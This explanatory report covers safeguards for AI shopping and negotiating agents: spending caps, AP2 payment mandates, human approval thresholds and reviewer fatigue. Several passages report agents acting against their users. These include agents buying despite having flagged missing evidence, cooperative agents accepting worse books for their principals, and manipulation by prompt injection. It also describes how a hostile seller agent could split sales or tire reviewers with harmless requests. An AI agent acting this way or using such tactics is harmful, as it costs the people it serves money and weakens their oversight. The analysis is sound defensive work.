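Anthropic's book exchange gives a rough idea of how much principals lose when their agents also consider the other side. The company told half of its agents to be ruthless and the other half to care also about everyone getting a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from the cheapest model to Opus brought about six times as much. Some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one, 凤凰网 reports. The average loss was small, but it fell on those principals, and Anthropic had chosen the instruction. Trading unwanted books among colleagues also leaves far more room for mutual gain than haggling over one price, where any concession to one side is a loss to the other.

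An agent's duties to its principal and to the other side conflict more over money than over negotiating methods. An agent can refuse to lie about goods, plant instructions for the other agent or accept an obviously mistaken offer, and its principal will usually lose little. Courts are most likely to undo deals won in those ways, so even a selfish principal has some reason to want an agent that avoids them. An agent could also decline a deal when the other agent's messages show that the other principal would lose money. Weak models sometimes agree to such contracts, so this rule could prevent harm.

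Beyond that, loyalty to the principal seems the better default when the price lies within the bargaining range. An agent that knows a stranger only through a few messages can't easily judge who deserves a discount. Principals who want to be generous can say so in the signed document. Rules that bind every seller, such as a right to cancel, would then protect people with weak agents. American courts can already refuse to enforce grossly one-sided contracts under the doctrine of *unconscionability*. In 1969 a New York court used it to help a couple on welfare who had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. A laptop sold at twice its list price is less extreme, and a court might leave that bargain alone if nobody had lied.

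## Should the amount an agent can commit be capped?

A court will usually hold a buyer to the price her agent accepted, so a limit that prevents a bad deal helps her more than a legal argument afterwards. A spending cap enforced by software still works when a seller has fooled the agent. But a cap limits only the size of a loss, and many losses in the experiments were too small for any sensible cap to prevent.

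### Five kinds of cap

Caps can add up money in different ways, and each way leaves a gap.

| Cap | Example | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per deal | $70 a purchase | One ruinous price | Small losses on many deals |
| Per day or month | $200 a day | An agent that keeps on buying | Slow losses below the limit |
| Per counterparty | $100 a month to one seller | One dishonest seller taking the whole budget | A seller with several names |
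| On total exposure | $500 paid or promised at any time | Many deals failing together | Overpaying on deals that go through |
| Relative to a reference | 5% above the list price | Paying $2,000 for a $1,000 laptop | Unusual goods, or a false list price |

Total exposure is everything the principal could lose at a given moment. It includes goods she has paid for but not received and deals her agent has agreed to but not paid for, so it falls as the goods arrive.

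A daily cap would soon have stopped the larger Qwen3 model in Microsoft's market, which sometimes paid one business after another. For a selling agent, the equivalent of a per-deal cap is a minimum price. A minimum enforced in code would have prevented the AI shopkeeper from giving away a PlayStation 5.

### How a payment system enforces a cap

The simplest method is to give the agent its own *virtual card*, a card number with limits attached, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted shops. The card company declines any payment outside those limits, whatever the agent has agreed to. In PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026), Ryan Taylor of the payments company WEX argues that such controls, which businesses already use, could solve one of the hardest problems with agents.

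Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adds proof of what the user authorised. Google announced it in September 2025 and later contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure sign-in standards. A working group there, chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa, is using it as a starting point for a common standard.

AP2 relies on *mandates*, signed digital records of what an agent may do. In the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and a payment mandate covers what it may pay. A mandate is *open* while it states only limits and *closed* once it records a particular purchase. The sample data concern a pair of gold sneakers. With those figures, a purchase made while the user is away goes like this:

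1. The shopping agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair of the sneakers from one shop, and an open payment mandate for up to $200, payable only to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model behind it, shows the user both mandates. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
3. She leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs an order for $199.
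4. The agent writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own digital key, which the open mandates identify.
5. A *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures, the payee and whether $199 is within the $200 limit. If everything matches, it releases a payment token for this order.
6. The shop checks the order against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.

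If the agent had agreed to $230, the wallet would have refused at step 5 and no money would have moved. AP2 requires ordinary code for every check, even at a company that uses a language model for its messages. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* explains why. It assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model, including the buyer's own agent, as a potential attacker. The limits are meant to cap the damage when the agent chooses badly.

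For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a budget. Before each payment, the checker adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under that mandate. If the budget is $1,000 and the agent has spent $850, a $150 payment passes and a $200 payment fails.

A signed limit protects people only if some company's software enforces it correctly. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents. The sneaker data follow this rule and give $200 as 20000, but another example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that confused dollars with cents would set the cap a hundred times too high or too low. FARIGATE, a small vendor, sells software that checks AP2 mandates. The software records budgets and limits on repeat purchases but does not yet enforce them.

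Card networks are building similar schemes. Visa designed its Intelligent Commerce service to issue payment tokens that only one agent can use and to keep that agent's payments in line with the instructions the user approved.

### What the payment system cannot see

AP2's checks begin at checkout. The specification does not cover catalogues or the messages agents exchange before an order exists. A wallet can therefore confirm that a $199 price is below a $200 cap, but it cannot detect that another shop charges $120 for the same item. It also cannot cancel a promise the agent has already made in a message.

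The companies that handle the payment receive only a *hash* of the order, a code that identifies it without revealing its contents. This protects the buyer's privacy, but it means they cannot check the goods themselves. AP2 leaves the shop to check that the goods match the checkout mandate, and a dishonest shop has little reason to reject its own order. The buyer is protected later, in a dispute, when the signed order and mandates show what each side agreed to.

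Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, an openly published format for recording what a user told an agent to do, has a similar gap. Software checks the amount, payee and merchant at the time of payment. But according to a copy of the project's own description on ecosyste.ms, the product's name, brand, colour and size only provide context. A seller could probably send a jacket in the wrong size without failing any of the automatic checks.

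PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that with an ordinary card, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In a business example from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a company approves a renewal with one supplier, and its agent finds a cheaper quote from another. The agent could pay the second supplier without exceeding the card's limit, but the company never approved that supplier.

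Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent includes a limit relative to the market price. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes separate checks for conditions outside the transaction, and the market price would be a natural one to include. AP2 lets anyone define a new kind of limit if they specify how to check it. But a checker must refuse any payment that carries a limit it does not recognise, so a rule against paying more than 5% above the list price would block purchases until wallets and payment companies adopted it.

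If the reference price comes from the seller's own listing, the seller can raise the listing before offering a "discount". Prices from several other shops are harder to fake, but they don't help if the sellers are colluding to keep prices high.

### What products offered in 2026

In 2026, products mostly let customers choose their own spending caps. In October, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, due to launch in November, which let shoppers set a spending limit and require approval before an agent completes a purchase (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*). Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* gives businesses tools that let their customers set limits. Dakota, whose software sends payments in digital dollars, offers caps per transaction, per payee, and per week, month or lifetime, and its list of caps shows no default amounts.

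Leaving the limit to the user is reasonable for a company with a purchasing department. But a shopper trying her first agent has little idea how often agents overpay, and would probably benefit from a cautious default.

Some banks have in effect set the limit at zero for agents they have not approved. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with credit card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Cross reports that Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab also stop unauthorised agents from moving customers' money. By contrast, Mercury, which provides financial services to businesses, began issuing cards to agents themselves in August, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026).

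### Small losses that add up

In Project Deal, buyers with the weaker model paid $2.45 more per item, on items costing about $20. An agent that overpaid by that much on 200 purchases would lose $490, and a $50 cap on each purchase would not block any of them. A total budget would not catch the problem either. With $4,000 to spend on $20 items, the agent would buy 178 instead of 200, and its principal might notice the shortage without learning the cause.

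To catch steady overpayment, the software has to add up the overpayment itself. It could record the gap between each price and a reference price, and stop the agent when the total gap reaches a set limit. A single gap is weak evidence of overpayment because reference prices for second-hand goods are rough. Suppose fair prices scatter around the reference with a standard deviation of $4. Over 200 fair deals, the total gap would have a standard deviation of about $57 (4 × √200). A limit of $150 would wrongly stop an agent paying fair prices in fewer than 1 in 100 such runs. It would stop the overpaying agent after about 61 purchases, when it had lost $150 instead of $490.

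This works only if the reference prices are right on average and the agent makes many similar purchases. An agent that buys a restaurant's ingredients every day would have plenty of data within a few months, but one that buys a household one sofa a year would never collect enough.

### Splitting one purchase into several

A seller can get around a per-deal cap by splitting the sale. If the buyer's agent cannot pay more than $70 at a time, the seller's agent can offer a chair for $60 and then charge $45 for its armrests and delivery. Each payment is under the cap, but the buyer pays $105 in total. The buyer's agent might even suggest the split, since that would let it finish the job.

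AP2 has some protection against this. The items and quantities in the order must match the checkout mandate exactly, and the agent may not use the same open mandate for a second order unless the first one failed. The agent's own software must follow the rule against reuse, but payment companies can choose whether to reject duplicates. Matching the items also requires a list of acceptable products in advance, which works much better for new sneakers than for a used chair or a kitchen repair.

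A cap on the running total is the more general remedy, but it is easy to set up badly. Dakota warns that customers most often authorise more than they intended by confusing a shared budget with a limit per payee. A shared cap of $10,000 a month covers all payees together, but the same cap per payee would let an agent pay three payees $30,000 in total. Dakota's monthly limits also reset each calendar month, so an agent could spend $10,000 on 31 January and another $10,000 the next day. A cap over any 30 consecutive days would prevent this.

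Changing an agent's limit can reset its spending total. To do this, Dakota's customers used to have to cancel the mandate and create another, which gave the agent a fresh budget without warning. According to Dakota's *Amend a mandate*, past spending now carries over, so an agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit has $11,000 left when its principal raises the limit to $20,000.

### When the seller learns the cap

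Some ways of using an agent reveal its budget to sellers from the start. *Agents of Commerce*, an article about AP2, gives the example of a user who gives an agent a holiday destination and a budget. The agent sends both to many sellers' agents, which put together matching packages. Competition might hold prices down, but the packages could also all be priced just under the budget.

Signed mandates can reveal the cap too. Under AP2, agents should disclose only the limits that a check requires, but nobody can check a maximum without seeing it. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the seller's payment processor also checks payment mandates, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a seller to act as its own processor. By then the seller has already signed the price and cannot raise it, but it can use what it learned in the next sale. A shop that sees a $200 limit on a $120 order knows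 the customer's agent could have paid more. To prevent this, the wallet could check the limit itself and pass on only the closed mandate, which shows the price but not the cap.

### Should the cap be lower when the seller is an agent?

Suppose again that the chair is worth $70 to the buyer and that a seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $70. The buyer can cap her agent at $70, her true limit, or at $55. The table shows her average gain per attempt, counting a failed attempt as zero. A fixed-price shop charges its minimum.

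| Seller | Cap of $70 | Cap of $55 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop with a fixed price | $15.00 | $11.25 |
| Agent that settles halfway between its minimum and the cap | $7.50 | $9.38 |
| Agent that learns the cap and charges it | $0 | $7.50 |

The lower cap makes her miss some chairs she would have been glad to buy, and with a fixed price that is its only effect. When an agent negotiates the price, the cap also lowers what she pays for the chairs she does buy, which more than makes up for the ones she misses. The benefit is largest when her agent is weak. In Microsoft's 2026 bargaining test, buying agents kept almost none of the surplus, close to the $0 in the last row.

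Prompt injection is a further reason for a lower cap. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker with ten attempts was about seven times as likely to succeed as an attacker with one. If a successful attack takes the whole cap, and hostile sellers are equally common among shops and agents, a $10 cap on a ten-message negotiation gives the buyer about the same expected loss as a $70 cap on a single web page. Newer models resist much better, so the expected loss would be smaller in both settings.

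A $10 cap would also rule out every chair in the example, including those from honest sellers, because a cap applies to honest and hostile agents alike. Even the $55 cap loses a quarter of the total gain from trade, $3.75 out of every $15. A cap also works only while sellers believe it. If the buyer's agent can ask her for more money whenever talks stall, a patient selling agent has an incentive to stall.

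Low caps also limit agents to cheap purchases, where comparing quotes saves the least money. A $50 cap on all negotiated deals would protect a buyer from a large loss on a kitchen repair, but it would also keep the agent from helping with the repair.

The buyer's software may not detect whether the seller is an agent. A selling agent could post its opening offer as a fixed price to qualify for the higher cap, and an ordinary web shop can also steer a buying agent, as sponsored placement did in the tests by Li and colleagues. Whether the seller is an agent matters less than whether an independent source can confirm the price and what the seller would lose by cheating. It makes sense to keep the full cap when other sellers' prices are available for comparison, and to lower it when the only evidence for the price is what the two agents wrote to each other.

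The user could express much of this in AP2 by signing two mandates, one with a high limit that names the shops she trusts and one with a low limit that allows any seller. Her agent could not use the high limit with a stranger, because the payee check would fail. She could add a seller to the trusted list after several honest deliveries. But a fraudster could earn a place there with cheap goods and then cheat on an expensive one, so even the high limit should stay below the profit a seller can expect from keeping her as a customer.

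## When should a person have to approve the deal?

A spending cap lets through any bad purchase that costs less than the cap. *Human sign-off*, a rule that a person must approve a deal before it binds, might stop some of those purchases. The person has to approve before the agent accepts, because two agents can form a contract that nobody has reviewed.

### Five rules for involving a person

Take the second-hand desk chair again. The buyer could choose any of these rules for her agent:

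| Rule | When she hears about the chair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every deal | Before her agent accepts any price | She may stop reading the requests |
| Approve above a threshold | Before acceptance, if the price is over, say, $50 | Small losses add up unseen |
| Approve on warning signs | Before acceptance, if something looks wrong | Software has to recognise the signs |
| Cancel afterwards | After the purchase, with a week to undo it | Many sellers refuse returns |
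| No approval | When the chair arrives | Nobody catches the agent's mistakes |

The research teams that have let agents trade with each other do not recommend the last rule. *Magentic Marketplace* favours designs in which agents assist people instead of replacing them, "particularly for high-stakes transactions", and gain autonomy as they prove trustworthy. Anthropic ran Project Deal without approvals, but said in a footnote that it does not think agents should operate this way in the real world.

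Regulators take a similar position. According to the law firm Ashurst, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority lists mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions as one safeguard for agents that negotiate and buy for consumers. The framework for AI agents from Singapore's regulator IMDA calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether the people approving them are still effective. Someone has to define terms like "high-stakes" as an amount of money or a list of conditions before software can apply them.

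Survey results conflict on whether people would let an agent buy without their approval. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (ConsumerAffairs, 2026) reports that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving that transaction. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Someone who would let an agent reorder only dishwasher tablets could say yes in the ConsumerAffairs survey and no in the other.

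### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth, on average:

value = chance of a bad deal × chance the reviewer catches it × loss avoided

A review is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Suppose a review takes two minutes of a buyer's time, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. Her agent is about to pay $500 for a washing machine. There is a 5% chance that the deal is bad and would lose her $200, and she would notice 40% of bad deals. The review is worth 0.05 × 0.40 × $200 = $4, so she should do it. For a $20 lamp with a possible loss of $5 and the same percentages, a review is worth $0.10, which is less than it costs. At these rates, the possible loss has to reach $50 before a review pays for itself.

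The formula leaves out the good deals that reviewers turn down. If she refuses 10% of good offers on the washing machine, and each would have left her $30 better off, her refusals cost her an average of $2.85 per offer (0.95 × 0.10 × $30). After subtracting that and the cost of her time, only 15 cents of the original $4 remains. If the seller must approve too, and also refuses 10% of good deals, 19% of good deals fail. She can reduce this cost by sending the agent back with a question instead of refusing.

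The 40% is the least certain number in the calculation. A company could estimate the chance and size of a bad deal from its past purchases, but few people know how often they would notice one. If she caught only 10% of bad deals, the washing machine review would be worth exactly the $1 it costs.

### How often people catch a bad request

The largest test concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Reviewing the washing machine deal would be worth $1.36 at a refusal rate of 13.6%, and 50 cents at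 5%.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so a person reviewing only what the check had passed would have added almost nothing. The testers may look worse than real users because they had no projects of their own at risk and because Anthropic was making a case for replacing the requests with its own check.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention when a decision calls for an opinion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

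Some users turn off approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of mishaps with agents and found that 80 involved users who had approved everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Another 31 involved requests that showed a command but not what it would do. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A shopping agent that raised its user's spending limit after ten approvals in a row might be responding to her tiredness.

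People did much better with everyday purchases in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Among the 34 people who had to approve every action, 12 let the agent add $12 of travel insurance and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass, so about two-thirds stopped each purchase. They faced only 18 requests and needed no technical knowledge to answer the main question, which was whether they had asked for the action.

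A second group in that study first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the agent asked, 61% approved the insurance and 61% the lounge pass, nearly twice the rate in the first group. This comparison includes only people whose rules led the agent to ask, so it cannot show that writing the rules made them laxer. Participants reported feeling in control whichever system they used, so a user's confidence is a poor guide to how often she catches problems.

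A person asked to approve a deal will probably catch some kinds of mistakes more easily than others, because people know what they own and what they asked for but often don't know what a thing should cost. The Project Deal volunteer whose agent bought him a snowboard he already owned would have spotted the problem at a glance. But participants rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's, so asking them only to approve a $38 price might have caught very few of the bad prices.

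### What the reviewer needs to see

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much people's decisions improve when they have more information. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that only earlier steps revealed. In one example, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but it built the report from data the user had told it not to share.

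| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests stopped | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Real reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of bad requests than in any row, because bad requests would be far rarer than one in two and people would stop expecting them.

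More information still seems worthwhile. Going from the first row to the last would add about $3 to the value of reviewing the washing machine, and would cost about 14 cents in extra time and about $1.70 in good deals wrongly refused.

To judge a negotiated price, the reviewer needs quotes from rival sellers, a reference price, and a record of the bargaining, all of which a short description leaves out. In the earlier example, a buyer's agent paid $2,000 for a $1,000 laptop after the shop's agent lied about the manufacturer. A request to approve "laptop, $2,000, within your $2,200 limit" would have looked fine to her. Quotes of around $1,000 from three other shops would have shown her that the price was too high, and the record would have shown her the claim about the manufacturer, which she could have checked with one search. A request without this information could leave her worse off than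 no request, because once she has approved the price she can no longer argue that her agent exceeded its authority.

The agent that made the deal should not write the summary. If a seller has manipulated it, its account of the deal will be wrong in the seller's favour, and its user is unlikely to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had turned against them, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the person's work and took little effort to check. Hossain and colleagues built a system that takes its facts from a separate record of what the agent did and never reads the agent's own account. In a test without human reviewers, it detected 89% of violations, so reviewers would not have been shown about one in ten.

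A company can also measure its reviewers' catch rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. A purchasing department could occasionally insert an inflated quote and have software cancel the order if a reviewer approves it. The estimate would be rough at first. Catching 8 of 20 planted quotes suggests a rate of 40%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A household that buys a few things a month would never plant enough errors to get a useful estimate.

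### Asking less often

If a reviewer's attention runs out, reviewing every deal can be less safe than reviewing only the riskiest ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect for a fixed number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw all 125 actions, but 42% got through when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of them. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a study with people. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they were far from perfect at the start.

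An attacker could deliberately tire a reviewer with harmless requests. In the same simulation, a system that referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let a hidden malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that referred 26% of routine actions still stopped it every time. A dishonest seller's agent could try this by sending a series of small amendments that each need approval, followed by a harmful one. The buyer's software should limit how many approval requests any one seller can trigger.

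Asking people to approve fewer actions does not guarantee that they will review each one more carefully. In a third group in Yan's simulation, a model approved eight actions itself and referred ten to the user, including all seven that nobody had asked for. These users stopped 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed all eighteen. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone.

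Choosing which deals to refer to a person is also difficult. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to play a shopper and decide how far an agent could go without asking, across 270 purchases of clothes and hotel rooms. In the most favourable cases, the item or room suited the shopper, the price was normal, and the shopper could return or cancel the purchase. People still chose "confirm first" in 33 of these 63 judgements and "buy automatically" in 26.

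Researchers tested sixteen AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on similar cases. Many bought even when the product information did not settle the shopper's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. In 60% of these purchases, the model had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting. An instruction to ask when unsure is therefore a weak safeguard. A separate, cheaper model that checked only whether the evidence answered the concern caught every such purchase, and it sent the shopper about a quarter as many requests as a rule of always asking would. The test was easy, though, because the researchers had created the weak cases by removing or contradicting the evidence.

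The 16 models almost never exceeded a stated price ceiling, but when told to buy freely they held back on only 10% of non-refundable hotel bookings and 17% of final-sale clothes. Ordinary code can check, without a model, whether a sale is final, whether the buyer has dealt with the seller before and how far the price is from a reference price, and refer the deal to a person if any of these looks wrong.

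People also differ in which purchases they want to approve themselves. After 30 to 40 decisions by one person, a simple statistical model could correctly predict about 79% of the time whether that person would allow an automatic purchase, though what it learned from clothes did not carry over to hotels. People made those decisions deliberately, for a study, and a model trained on approvals clicked through at the end of a long day would learn the wrong preferences.

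### Offers that expire while a person decides

Approval takes time, and the seller may withdraw the offer or sell to someone else in the meantime. Buying agents in Microsoft's market usually took the first proposal, so a seller facing such buyers has little reason to wait for a slower buyer.

The cost of waiting for a person's approval depends on what is for sale. There is only one second-hand chair, so someone else may buy it while the buyer decides. If the chance of that is 20% and she would gain $20 from the chair, waiting costs her $4 on average. Reviewing the $50 purchase is worth at most $1 at the rates used above, even if a bad deal means losing the whole price, so she should let her agent buy it. Waiting costs her little with the washing machine, because dozens of shops sell it and she can buy from another if she loses one shop's offer.

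Sellers could use short deadlines to escape review. When Shimizu and colleagues added a low-stock warning to items with poor evidence, the models bought 12 percentage points more often under the most permissive instruction, whereas people became more cautious. A buying agent could ask the seller to hold the price for an hour. This costs a shop with plenty of stock almost nothing, so a refusal from such a shop is also a warning sign. If the buyer has not answered within the hour, the deal should lapse. Otherwise a seller could get its deals approved by making offers while the buyer is asleep.

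### Cancelling afterwards

A cancellation period lets the agent accept a deal at once and the user judge it later, perhaps with the goods in front of her. She can also review a week's purchases in one sitting. Yan suggests a short version for actions that are easy to reverse, in which the agent goes ahead after a countdown unless the user stops it.

In a survey by the marketing company RTB House, reported by Retail Dive, 42% of American millennials said they would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the purchases within seven days. About a third would do so without the right of return. The difference is fairly small, perhaps because returning things is a nuisance or because many shops already accept returns.

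A right to cancel only helps if somebody notices the problem, so it does little about a price that looks normal but is $10 too high. It also doesn't work for a restaurant meal, a finished kitchen repair or a chair from a private seller who doesn't want it back. Agents could also abuse it. If cancelling were free, a buying agent could agree to buy five chairs, keep the best one and cancel the rest, leaving four sellers with chairs they might have sold to other buyers. Sellers would raise their prices to cover this, or ask for a deposit.

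### Setting a threshold below a cap

A spending cap works even when the buyer is tired, but an attentive person with the right information can judge whether a $60 chair is worth $60, which software that checks only the amount cannot do. With both in place, the agent buys alone below a threshold, a person approves anything between the threshold and the cap, and software refuses anything above the cap.

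Suppose a bad deal loses 40% of the price, as with the washing machine, and a review costs $1. The table uses the rule for when review pays to calculate the price above which a review is worthwhile. It ignores good deals that reviewers refuse.

| Chance the reviewer catches a bad deal | Threshold if 5% of deals are bad | Threshold if 20% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests) | $1,000 | $250 |
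| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers on average) | $368 | $92 |
| 40% (the example above) | $125 | $31 |
| 76% (the best screen tested by Hossain and colleagues) | $66 | $16 |

A buyer might reasonably use the right-hand column for unfamiliar sellers and the middle one for shops she knows. If she hardly ever notices a bad deal, as in the first row, she gains little by reviewing purchases under $1,000 and should rely on a lower cap instead. A better screen would let her use a lower threshold, but that means more requests, and if these tire her, her catch rate will fall and the right threshold will rise again. It is safer to estimate how many requests she will read properly, perhaps a few a week, and set the threshold to produce about that many.

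Approval should let her stop a deal below the cap but not raise the cap during a negotiation, because raising it would reward sellers for stalling. Sellers could also split a sale to stay under the approval threshold, as they could with a per-deal cap. To prevent this, software can total everything the agent has bought since her last review and show her the whole list once the total reaches, say, $125. One $1 review then covers several small purchases, as long as she can still return them.
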